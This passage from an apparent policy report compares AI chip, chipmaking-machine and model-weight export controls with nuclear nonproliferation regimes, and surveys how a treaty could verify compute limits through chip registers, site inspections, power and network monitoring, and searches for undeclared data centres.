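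The United States settled on a narrower rule. Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau, the Commerce Department's export control office, chose these countries because it sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Suppliers following the dual-use nuclear guidelines similarly consider whether a buyer has weak export and transit controls. The US rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, which no one had enforced.

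The bureau also threatens import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower standing in the American system for governments that tolerate evasion. The nuclear group has no such penalties, even for its own members.

American law also handles resale differently. The United States claims authority over the chip itself, wherever it is, instead of relying on a promise from the buyer's government, so a company in Malaysia may need an American licence to sell its chips to a buyer in a neighbouring country. The claim extends to many chips made abroad with American technology. It is effective as long as manufacturers need that technology, but foreign governments haven't agreed to it and may not help enforce it.

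### How many chips are smuggled

No reliable count exists of the chips that reach China illegally, and the available figures come from very different methods. Prosecutions give a minimum. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips over about eight months. At a rough price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips.

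The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in three months. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the trade.

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated how many AI chips were smuggled in 2024. They drew on reported smuggling operations and allowed for unreported ones. Their central estimate was 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The range is wide because the result depends heavily on how much smuggling went unreported.

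These figures suggest that smuggling is not negligible, but they don't show that the controls are useless. A country that secretly obtains enough enriched uranium for one bomb can build one, whereas a company that smuggles a tenth of the chips it wants still has only a tenth of the computing power. Smugglers also charge more and cannot offer the manufacturer's support. Chip controls can therefore still slow a competitor, provided that the number of smuggled chips remains small compared with what the competitor needs.

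Denial notices would help if several governments licensed chip sales. A front company refused a licence in Singapore might apply in Thailand, where an officer could find the earlier refusal. But the United States now makes most of the licensing decisions, and a refused buyer is more likely to look for a reseller that already has chips than to apply to another government. A useful system would have to warn distributors and data centre companies as well as governments, which would make it harder to keep the intelligence behind a refusal secret.

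### Chipmaking machines

The case for copying the Nuclear Suppliers Group is strongest for chipmaking machines. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. It sells them to a handful of chipmakers, so a licensing officer can know every buyer and every factory. The machines also need ASML's engineers, software and spare parts. A supplier that discovers a breach can therefore stop servicing a machine, which does more damage than ending reactor sales to a buyer whose reactor already runs.

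These controls also stay effective longer than controls on chips. A country without advanced lithography has to spend years developing its own, much as Iraq had to develop centrifuges when it couldn't buy them. Because one machine makes chips for years, refusing to export one prevents far more computing than refusing a single order of chips.

Differences between national rules weaken export controls on chipmaking equipment. If the United States bans a cleaning or etching machine that a Japanese company also sells, China loses little and the American manufacturer loses a customer. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) argues that Washington must rally its partners to keep such equipment out of China. A common control list would also address the manufacturers' complaint that their rivals get the business. But Dutch and Japanese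 companies earn a lot from China, and their governments may want more than membership in a suppliers' group in return for giving up those sales.

### Model weights

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in a little over two hours. Requiring the supplier's consent before retransfer would do little to control such a file. The centrifuge drawings that Stemmler took to Baghdad were also easy to copy, but Iraq still had to build the machines, whereas a company with stolen weights needs only enough chips to run them.

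The most useful condition of supply would therefore be security, like the physical protection required for nuclear material. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of protection for model weights, from SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL3 can probably stop criminal groups and dishonest employees, and one at SL5 can probably stop the most capable states. No company had reached SL3 by September 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). A government could bar a developer from sending its weights to any foreign data centre below a given level, but that would not help if thieves could take them from the developer's own computers.

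Under the Diffusion Rule, the United States briefly had an export control entry for the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The November 2026 rule removed the entry, as Morrison Foerster notes.

China has moved in the opposite direction, proposing controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers running a model abroad if the model contains restricted technology, but not foreign customers' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already published would be exempt, and later open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

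The draft is part of a wider revision of China's technology export list, which adds 40 entries in AI, solar power and biomedicine. The government would prohibit 14 of these exports and restrict the other 26, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The prohibited exports include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical information systems. Consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared.

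China's proposal shows that a government can write an export rule for models without stopping its companies from selling AI services. But China based its list on what it wants to keep to itself, and a suppliers' group would need to base its list on what members agree is dangerous no matter who has it. A model trained on Chinese government records, for example, may be no more dangerous than any other.

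Published model weights are the larger gap. If a group exempted them, as the nuclear guidelines exempt information in the public domain, any developer could bypass the rules by publishing. Without the exemption, governments would have to license publication, which is much closer to censorship than blocking the export of a lathe. As a compromise, the group might control only models that failed specific tests, for example on designing pathogens, but it would have to agree on the tests before a developer released the model, because published copies can't be recalled.

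### Rented computing

The American rule of November 2026 covers customers who only rent computing time, whom the nuclear guidelines probably don't cover. It is the most detailed attempt so far to apply export controls to remote access.

An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The data centre can be anywhere. Significant means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s. A data centre in Malaysia with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese companies and stay under the threshold, but renting 800 would exceed it.

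That threshold is low. If 760 H100s ran for 90 days at 40 percent of their top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵, more than eight times as much. The rule therefore affects many customers who are far from training a leading model. The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, and considers other applications case by case.

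Under the rule's version of retransfer consent, a data centre that bought chips for local customers needs a licence to start renting them to Chinese ones. A centre that was already doing so has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain one. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several buildings that function as a unit, because the bureau adds "linked data centers" together. It is less clear what happens if the customer rents from unrelated companies and connects the machines itself.

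Enforcement depends on the data centre knowing who its customers are and who owns them. These controls resemble the checks banks make against money laundering more than the controls on nuclear equipment. A bank can refuse a transfer from an anonymous company, but a patient criminal can set up a company with a respectable owner. Rented computing has an advantage over exported chips because the data centre keeps the chips and can cut a customer off as soon as it discovers that the customer has deceived it.

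### Two designs for an international system

All these measures are national. Belfield proposes turning them into an international treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that had failed to meet the safeguards of a new international AI agency. He models it on Article III of the NPT and would build it in four phases:

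1. Each advanced chip gets a unique number, and companies report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin with: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Members record who is responsible for each chip at every stage. If it disappears, the last recorded holder is accountable. Auditors check the registry at random.
3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips. These could confirm a chip's location, limit how many chips a buyer can connect, or stop a chip from working unless it receives regular approval.
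4. Members withhold the chips from states that stay outside the system.

Random checks can be effective because a large training run needs so many chips. If 1 percent of a company's chips were missing and auditors asked to see 300 chosen at random, they would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A company that had lost only ten chips out of 100,000 would almost certainly pass, but ten chips are far too few for a large training run.

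The third phase is riskier because a supplier that can switch off diverted chips can also switch off those in a hospital or an army. Buyers would have to trust the supplier never to use that power in a trade dispute, and many would rather buy a slower chip without the switch. Confirming a chip's location is less threatening. A server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an extra 8,000 kilometres each way would delay the reply by at least 80 milliseconds.

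An earlier proposal involved restrictions on imports as well as exports. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether that regulation met an agreed minimum standard. International aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering bodies work in a similar way. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips.

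The design has two strengths that the Nuclear Suppliers Group lacks. It would include reviews of how well governments apply the rules, and it could make enforcement a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country might then lose its own certificate.

The import ban is much less convincing. Companies use AI to write software, design parts and answer customers, and a customs officer can't tell whether a Brazilian car company used an uncertified model to design a brake. The ban might work for AI services and for software sold under a developer's name. If it applied to whole supply chains, it would either cover most of world trade or depend on declarations nobody could check.

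### Are chips like centrifuges?

Supporters of the comparison point out that advanced AI chips have few suppliers. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the nuclear list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making these chips have only one to three. These companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Five friendly governments can agree more easily than the 48 in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which have competing interests. No newcomer can quickly copy industries that took decades and trillions of dollars to build.

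That is a strong argument about today's supply, but concentration also makes the system fragile. If one of eight centrifuge-part exporters leaves the nuclear group, seven remain, whereas no other member could make up for the Netherlands if it stopped controlling lithography machines. The controls also give China a powerful reason to develop its own suppliers, and each one that succeeds permanently reduces the group's leverage. Belfield thought in 2024 that Chinese independence was years if not decades away.

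Civilian demand is the most obvious difference. Few companies need a centrifuge rotor, but nearly every industry wants AI computing. Belfield answers that the controls would cover only the most advanced AI chips, fewer than one in 400,000 chips. But these include the chips that ordinary data centres most want to buy. It would be more practical to license a data centre once and then let it buy within an agreed limit, as the Diffusion Rule intended.

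Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a threshold for them would need constant revision. Belfield sees this turnover as an advantage, because a country cannot stockpile chips and has to keep returning to the suppliers. This holds for a country that wants to compete with the best models, but a group that wants to do one harmful thing, such as writing a particular kind of malicious software, can keep using old chips for as long as they work.

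A more serious problem for the proposal is that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching the performance of a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about an eighth as many two years later. Nothing fixes the computing needed to train a dangerous model in the way that the laws of physics fix the work needed to separate uranium isotopes.

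Belfield accepts that his scheme would be much less useful if more computing stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to train efficiently on scattered machines. He argues that the leading models still require enormous projects. He expected that by 2030 the largest training run might use tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as the biggest nuclear power plants supply. No one could hide or smuggle that much equipment. If the worst dangers appear first in the largest models, controls on chips allow time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. A two-year delay would be worth having, but it would need to come with a plan for what to do when it ends.

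### What buyers would get in return

An AI agreement would need to offer buyers something comparable to the NPT's promises of peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament. Otherwise, they would see it as a cartel, even if it had good reasons for restricting sales.

Access to chips is the main incentive in Belfield's plan. The plan's international agency would also promote research and help to share the benefits of AI. Trager and colleagues would let a country without its own experts ask their proposed organisation to monitor its AI companies. They also want an international body to share safe AI technology widely.

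Access to AI chips is a weaker offer than it looks, because countries such as Brazil could buy them freely until the United States restricted them, and an agreement would only restore that access. Belfield expects that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the conditions. A more convincing offer would include things they could not otherwise get, such as guaranteed deliveries during a shortage or low-cost computing for universities and hospitals. A guarantee would also reassure countries that fear a supplier might cut them off for unrelated political reasons.

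The suppliers would have to accept the rules themselves, as members of the nuclear group do. The current American rule, by contrast, lets companies with American headquarters avoid the new licence requirement in the five countries with a diversion risk if the required reports are filed, while a Brazilian company building a data centre in Brazil can't. The security argument for this is that the bureau can supervise American companies more easily, but it also gives them an advantage over local competitors. Belfield's agreement is fairer in this respect, since every participating state would have to regulate its own developers to the same standard.

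### With China or against it

The Nuclear Suppliers Group includes Russia and China because all the main suppliers, despite their other disagreements, had an interest in keeping the number of nuclear-armed states small. American chip controls, by contrast, are meant to keep Chinese companies behind American ones in AI, so China cannot join in enforcing them. This makes the controls much more like CoCom than the nuclear group.

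Belfield concludes that China would probably stay out at first, and that the allies control enough of the supply to go ahead without it. He also argues that his agreement would be less hostile than the 2024 controls, because China could regain access by accepting verified safeguards. That would be an improvement if the offer were credible. China would have to believe that the United States would sell Chinese companies the best chips once they met the safety conditions, and American politicians who see the AI lead as a matter of national security have little reason to promise that.

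An allied group could work well for chips and chipmaking machines while the allies dominate both. It would do little about models, because a country refused an American model could use a Chinese one. AsiaOne reports that Chinese developers have gained customers abroad with cheaper and steadily improving models. China would be a capable supplier outside the group, as Pakistan was in Khan's time, but with a far larger industry.

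A group for models that lacked China would be missing one of the two most important suppliers. The two governments' interests overlap somewhat more on models than on chips. China's commerce ministry justified its draft partly by the danger of AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself, and the American bureau also cites cyberattacks among its reasons for controlling chips. In September 2026 the two countries set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI. They could begin by agreeing on a few abilities that neither wants in a freely available model, and by telling each other when they refuse to allow a model's release. This arrangement would be much smaller than the nuclear group, but each side could join it without giving up its own chip policy.

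## Declarations and inspections for AI computing

A suppliers' group for AI could record that a data centre in Malaysia had bought 10,000 chips, but its rules would not show how the data centre used them. Nuclear suppliers leave it to the IAEA to check how buyers use nuclear exports. Researchers have proposed similar systems for AI, in which governments would declare their large computing sites and let outsiders inspect them.

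### Four parts of an AI protocol

An AI counterpart to the Additional Protocol would need a substitute for each of the protocol's main tools.

| Additional Protocol | AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Registers of chips, data centres and large training runs | Companies sold millions of chips before any register existed |
| Complementary access | Visits to data centres, declared or not | Inspectors can count chips but can't see what they computed last month |
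| Managed access | Checks that do not expose model weights or customers' data | The secret and the evidence are often the same files |
| Environmental sampling | Measurements of power use and network traffic | The trace disappears unless an instrument records it |

Declarations would be the easiest part to copy. An inspector can count chips and compare their serial numbers with a register, whereas a nuclear plant's accounts always contain small measurement errors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans, has published a detailed treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would give each government 120 days to register every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Governments would update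 the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until the treaty body had certified its destruction, so that nobody could write off a working chip as scrap.

Secrets are harder to protect in a data centre than in a centrifuge workshop, where an inspector can swipe a covered machine for uranium dust without seeing its design. The best evidence of what a company has trained is its code, data and finished weights, which are also what it most wants to hide. The Additional Protocol requires only a general description of research, but the draft treaty requires a company to submit all the code and data for any training run above 10²² operations before the run starts. Inspectors could not take storage devices away, and the treaty body's staff would work under supervision. Even so, American and Chinese companies would have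 to show their methods to inspectors from each other's countries.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more discreet check. A device on the cable between a data centre and the outside world would record a hash of all the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the contents. If inspectors later questioned a certain week, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded hashes. The method works only if all data travels through the cable, so guards would also have to stop people from carrying disks out of the building.

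Cryptography might eventually protect secrets better. As a Lawfare article explains, a developer can run an agreed program on private data and prove that the result is correct without revealing the data. But such proofs take a lot of extra computing. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports measurements for running models, light fine-tuning and small-scale training, and lists seven unsolved research problems.

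IAEA inspectors found uranium dust at Varamin, but training an AI model leaves no similar residue. The model's weights and the data centre's logs may survive for years, but the operator can move or delete them. The physical traces are the chips' electricity use and heat, which inspectors can measure only while the chips are running, so they would need to install their instruments beforehand.

### How many chips a large run needs

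Many proposals define a large training run by its total number of operations. In 2024, Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose a developer gets 40 percent of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip would perform 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would therefore take about 32,000 chips.

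Nvidia's B200, a chip widely used in 2026, is about 2.25 times as fast. Training methods also improve, so a developer may later reach the same ability with a tenth of the operations.

| Chip | Chips needed for 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | Chips needed after a tenfold efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| B200 | 14,000 | 1,400 |

At the pace Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a tenfold gain takes a little over two years. A developer can also use fewer chips for longer. About 8,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ operations in a year.

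### Why a critical mass does not age

The IAEA's nearest equivalent is its "significant quantity" of plutonium, the 8 kilograms it counts as enough for a bomb. A chain reaction needs enough plutonium for neutrons to hit other nuclei before they escape, and the physics of those collisions does not change. Better designs can use less plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, so critics have good reason to think the IAEA's figure is too high. But the amount needed has not fallen tenfold every few years, whereas the computing needed for a given AI ability may be falling that fast.

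Plutonium stays where it is until someone moves it, so inspectors can track it by measuring what enters and leaves a plant. Computing operations leave no material to measure, and the same chips could train a forbidden model and then answer customers' questions a few months later.

Limiting computing is a substitute for limiting a model's dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. An agency would therefore have to keep lowering the computing limit. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would give an international agency this power. Under the draft treaty, the head of the treaty body could change the limit immediately for thirty days if waiting posed a security risk, but keeping the change would require American and Chinese approval. That is much faster than the procedure for the Additional Protocol's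 annexes, which governments have apparently never amended.

Each reduction in the threshold would bring in more sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 used more than 0.1 megawatts. The IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities, so an agency of similar size might be able to monitor the data centres above 10 megawatts, but not all those above 0.1 megawatts.

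Researchers also disagree about where to set the limit on training. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Using 320 H100 chips, a developer could exceed the lowest limit in 90 days.

### An international agency or a ban

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would set safety standards for the most advanced models, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from AI. It would grow in five phases:

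1. Government institutes test new models.
2. The institutes share their results and methods.
3. Governments agree on standards at international summits.
4. The agency monitors compliance, at first by checking published documents and later through remote checks of computing.
5. Inspectors try out visits to data centres.

Inspectors might open randomly chosen racks to check whether anyone had tampered with the chips' monitoring features. Belfield leaves these visits until last because governments often resist them. The IAEA's own standard inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency began work.

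The agency would allow large training runs that met its standards, much as the IAEA allows nuclear power. The draft treaty is much closer to a nuclear test ban. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that 50 to 100 models had exceeded by mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list.

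The draft would also require an operator to switch off a group of chips if inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing. This would give operators a strong reason to make inspection easy. The Additional Protocol has no equivalent rule, and a state that obstructs the IAEA can usually keep its reactors running during the diplomatic dispute.

The draft is weaker on who decides where inspectors go. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA itself chooses where to request access. Under the draft, a council initially made up of the United States and China would approve challenge inspections, which are visits to investigate a suspected violation. The council would make its "proactive" decisions by consensus, so if approving an inspection counts as one, either government could block a visit to its own sites.

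Past treaties suggest that under an American-Chinese agreement, the two countries would inspect each other rather than rely on an independent agency. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 two-party verification arrangements. Only about a quarter of the arrangements in larger treaties used a body created by the treaty itself. The university's Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies arms control, suggests a mixed system for AI with three layers of inspection.

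Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators such as METR work inside their companies since late 2026. The evaluators are there by agreement, and the companies can restrict what they publish, whereas a treaty inspector would have a legal right to enter and would report to other governments. One version of the draft treaty (*Article IX* on the If Anyone Builds It website) would place the treaty body's own auditors in selected high-risk organisations.

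### Detecting training at a declared site

Inspectors could combine several methods, each of which depends on a different assumption.

| Method | What it could detect | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Missing or extra chips | Inspectors know where to look |
| A current probe on each chip | Training during other declared work | The reference recordings are honest |
| A power meter for the whole site | The regular rhythm of a large training run | The operator cannot tamper with the meter |
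| Hashes of network traffic | Traffic that does not match declared work | No data leaves by another route |
| Repeating part of a declared run | A false description of the run | The developer has kept exact records |

Of these, counting chips is the most ready for use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

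Experiments suggest that power measurements can help distinguish a chip that is training a model from one that is answering users' questions, because its current fluctuates differently in each case. The classifier in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used readings from a probe around the power cables and identified training with 97 percent accuracy, even for families of models absent from its training data. It was less accurate against some attempts to disguise the training.

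A classifier of this kind learns from examples of forbidden work, so its makers have to anticipate how people might cheat. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded the supply current of an H200 chip doing permitted work and had a program flag anything that looked different. The program caught all 188 hidden periods of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But an operator who corrupted the reference recordings could train a model without setting off an alarm. The experiment also used only one chip and a small model.

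One power meter would be much cheaper to install than 32,000 probes. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of simulated power readings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. At that rate, a site that never trained a large model would trigger about three false alarms a day. Using a full day of readings made the method more reliable. In small-scale tests, disguising a run well enough to have some chance of escaping detection took roughly two to four times as much computing. The method still needs a trial at a real data centre.

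Repeating a declared run is more direct but takes a lot of computing. Repeating 1 percent of a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁴ operations, or about a month on a thousand H100s. Inspectors could instead repeat a much smaller part chosen at random, but they would need the developer's code, data and intermediate weights.

The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That seems realistic for declared sites, because a cheater would have to deceive several instruments at once, but it is much less realistic for undeclared sites.

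### Finding undeclared data centres

Satellites can spot a site with 10,000 H100s because it needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for about 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

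The original run on 32,000 H100s would use about 32 megawatts, so it would probably be visible from space. After a tenfold efficiency gain, the equivalent run would use about 3 megawatts and could easily go unnoticed. Koopmanschap and Barten add that deliberate concealment might hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest such sites would be difficult to hide.

Chips that companies have already sold are a further problem. Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but it located the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further research, which would be enough for about thirty simultaneous runs of 32,000 chips each. An AI agency therefore could not safely assume, as IAEA inspectors did before 1991, that a state's first declaration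 was complete.

An AI inspectorate would have to rely heavily on national intelligence services, as *Article X* on the If Anyone Builds It website says. The IAEA's investigation at Turquzabad also followed a lead from another government. Such leads are valuable, but governments choose which suspicions to share.

### Scattered chips and stolen weights

A developer could try to avoid detection by spreading a training run over many small sites. Forty sites with 800 H100s each would have 32,000 chips in total, and each site would use less than a megawatt. Slow connections between sites make such training harder, and forty sites need more staff and suppliers, any of whom might report the project. But researchers are developing training methods that need less communication, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect these to make computing limits harder to enforce.

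A chip register works better than satellite searches because it can reveal that chips are missing, wherever they are. It works best for new chips, since so few factories make them. The draft treaty goes further and restricts research on training spread across many sites. This would be much more intrusive than the Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare nuclear research but does not forbid it.

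Stolen weights are harder to deal with. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of 13 H100s, and the draft treaty does not require monitoring of clusters of 16 or fewer, so a thief could run the model at a site that nobody has to declare. Modifying the model need not take a large site either, since 32 H100s could reach the draft's limit for further training of an existing model, 10²³ operations, in 90 days.

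Scher and colleagues reply that governments must act before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run. In August 2025 they thought that existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. More than a year of progress has made that judgement much less certain. A better reply is that 13 chips can serve only a limited number of users, so anyone who wanted to run millions of copies would still need large data centres. But a small group that wanted help with a single cyberattack would not need them, so inspections cannot make up for poor security at the companies that hold the weights.

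### Military data centres

Governments are unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine the computers they use for intelligence and weapons. The nuclear-weapon states' Additional Protocols exclude military work, and that exclusion does little harm. Under an AI agreement, however, a military data centre would be an obvious place for a government to do forbidden training.

The draft treaty proposes lighter checks for sensitive sites, with more automatic instruments and less access for foreigners. The 1987 American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. Inspectors at former missile factories could weigh vehicles at the gate, and sometimes x-ray them, but could not go inside. A power meter outside a military data centre would work similarly. However, Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak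 limit on how much hidden computing could have taken place.

Governments could also limit the number of chips at exempt sites. With 1,000 H100s, a military data centre would take almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations. But after a tenfold efficiency gain, it could train an equally capable model in less than ten months, so this limit would have to fall too.

### No agreement to build on

The Additional Protocol adds to a safeguards agreement that a state already has. No such agreement exists for AI, which is outside the IAEA's mandate. The United States and China have only begun to talk, and Washington left chip controls out of the incident-reporting system it proposed in September 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI,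 a promise that inspectors could not verify by counting chips. Neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Supporters of verification reply that the technical work should not wait for a treaty. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes from the nuclear record that governments could manage the foreseeable problems of checking an AI agreement if they made certain preparations. Reliable verification methods could also make an agreement easier to reach. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers, argues that countries can pursue shared safety commitments with more confidence if they can check that others are keeping them.

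Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions later, much as nuclear export reporting began as a voluntary scheme. The United States and China could begin by exchanging lists of their civilian data centres above 10 megawatts. Each can already see most of the other's large sites by satellite, so the lists would reveal few secrets, and each government could check the other's list against its own images.
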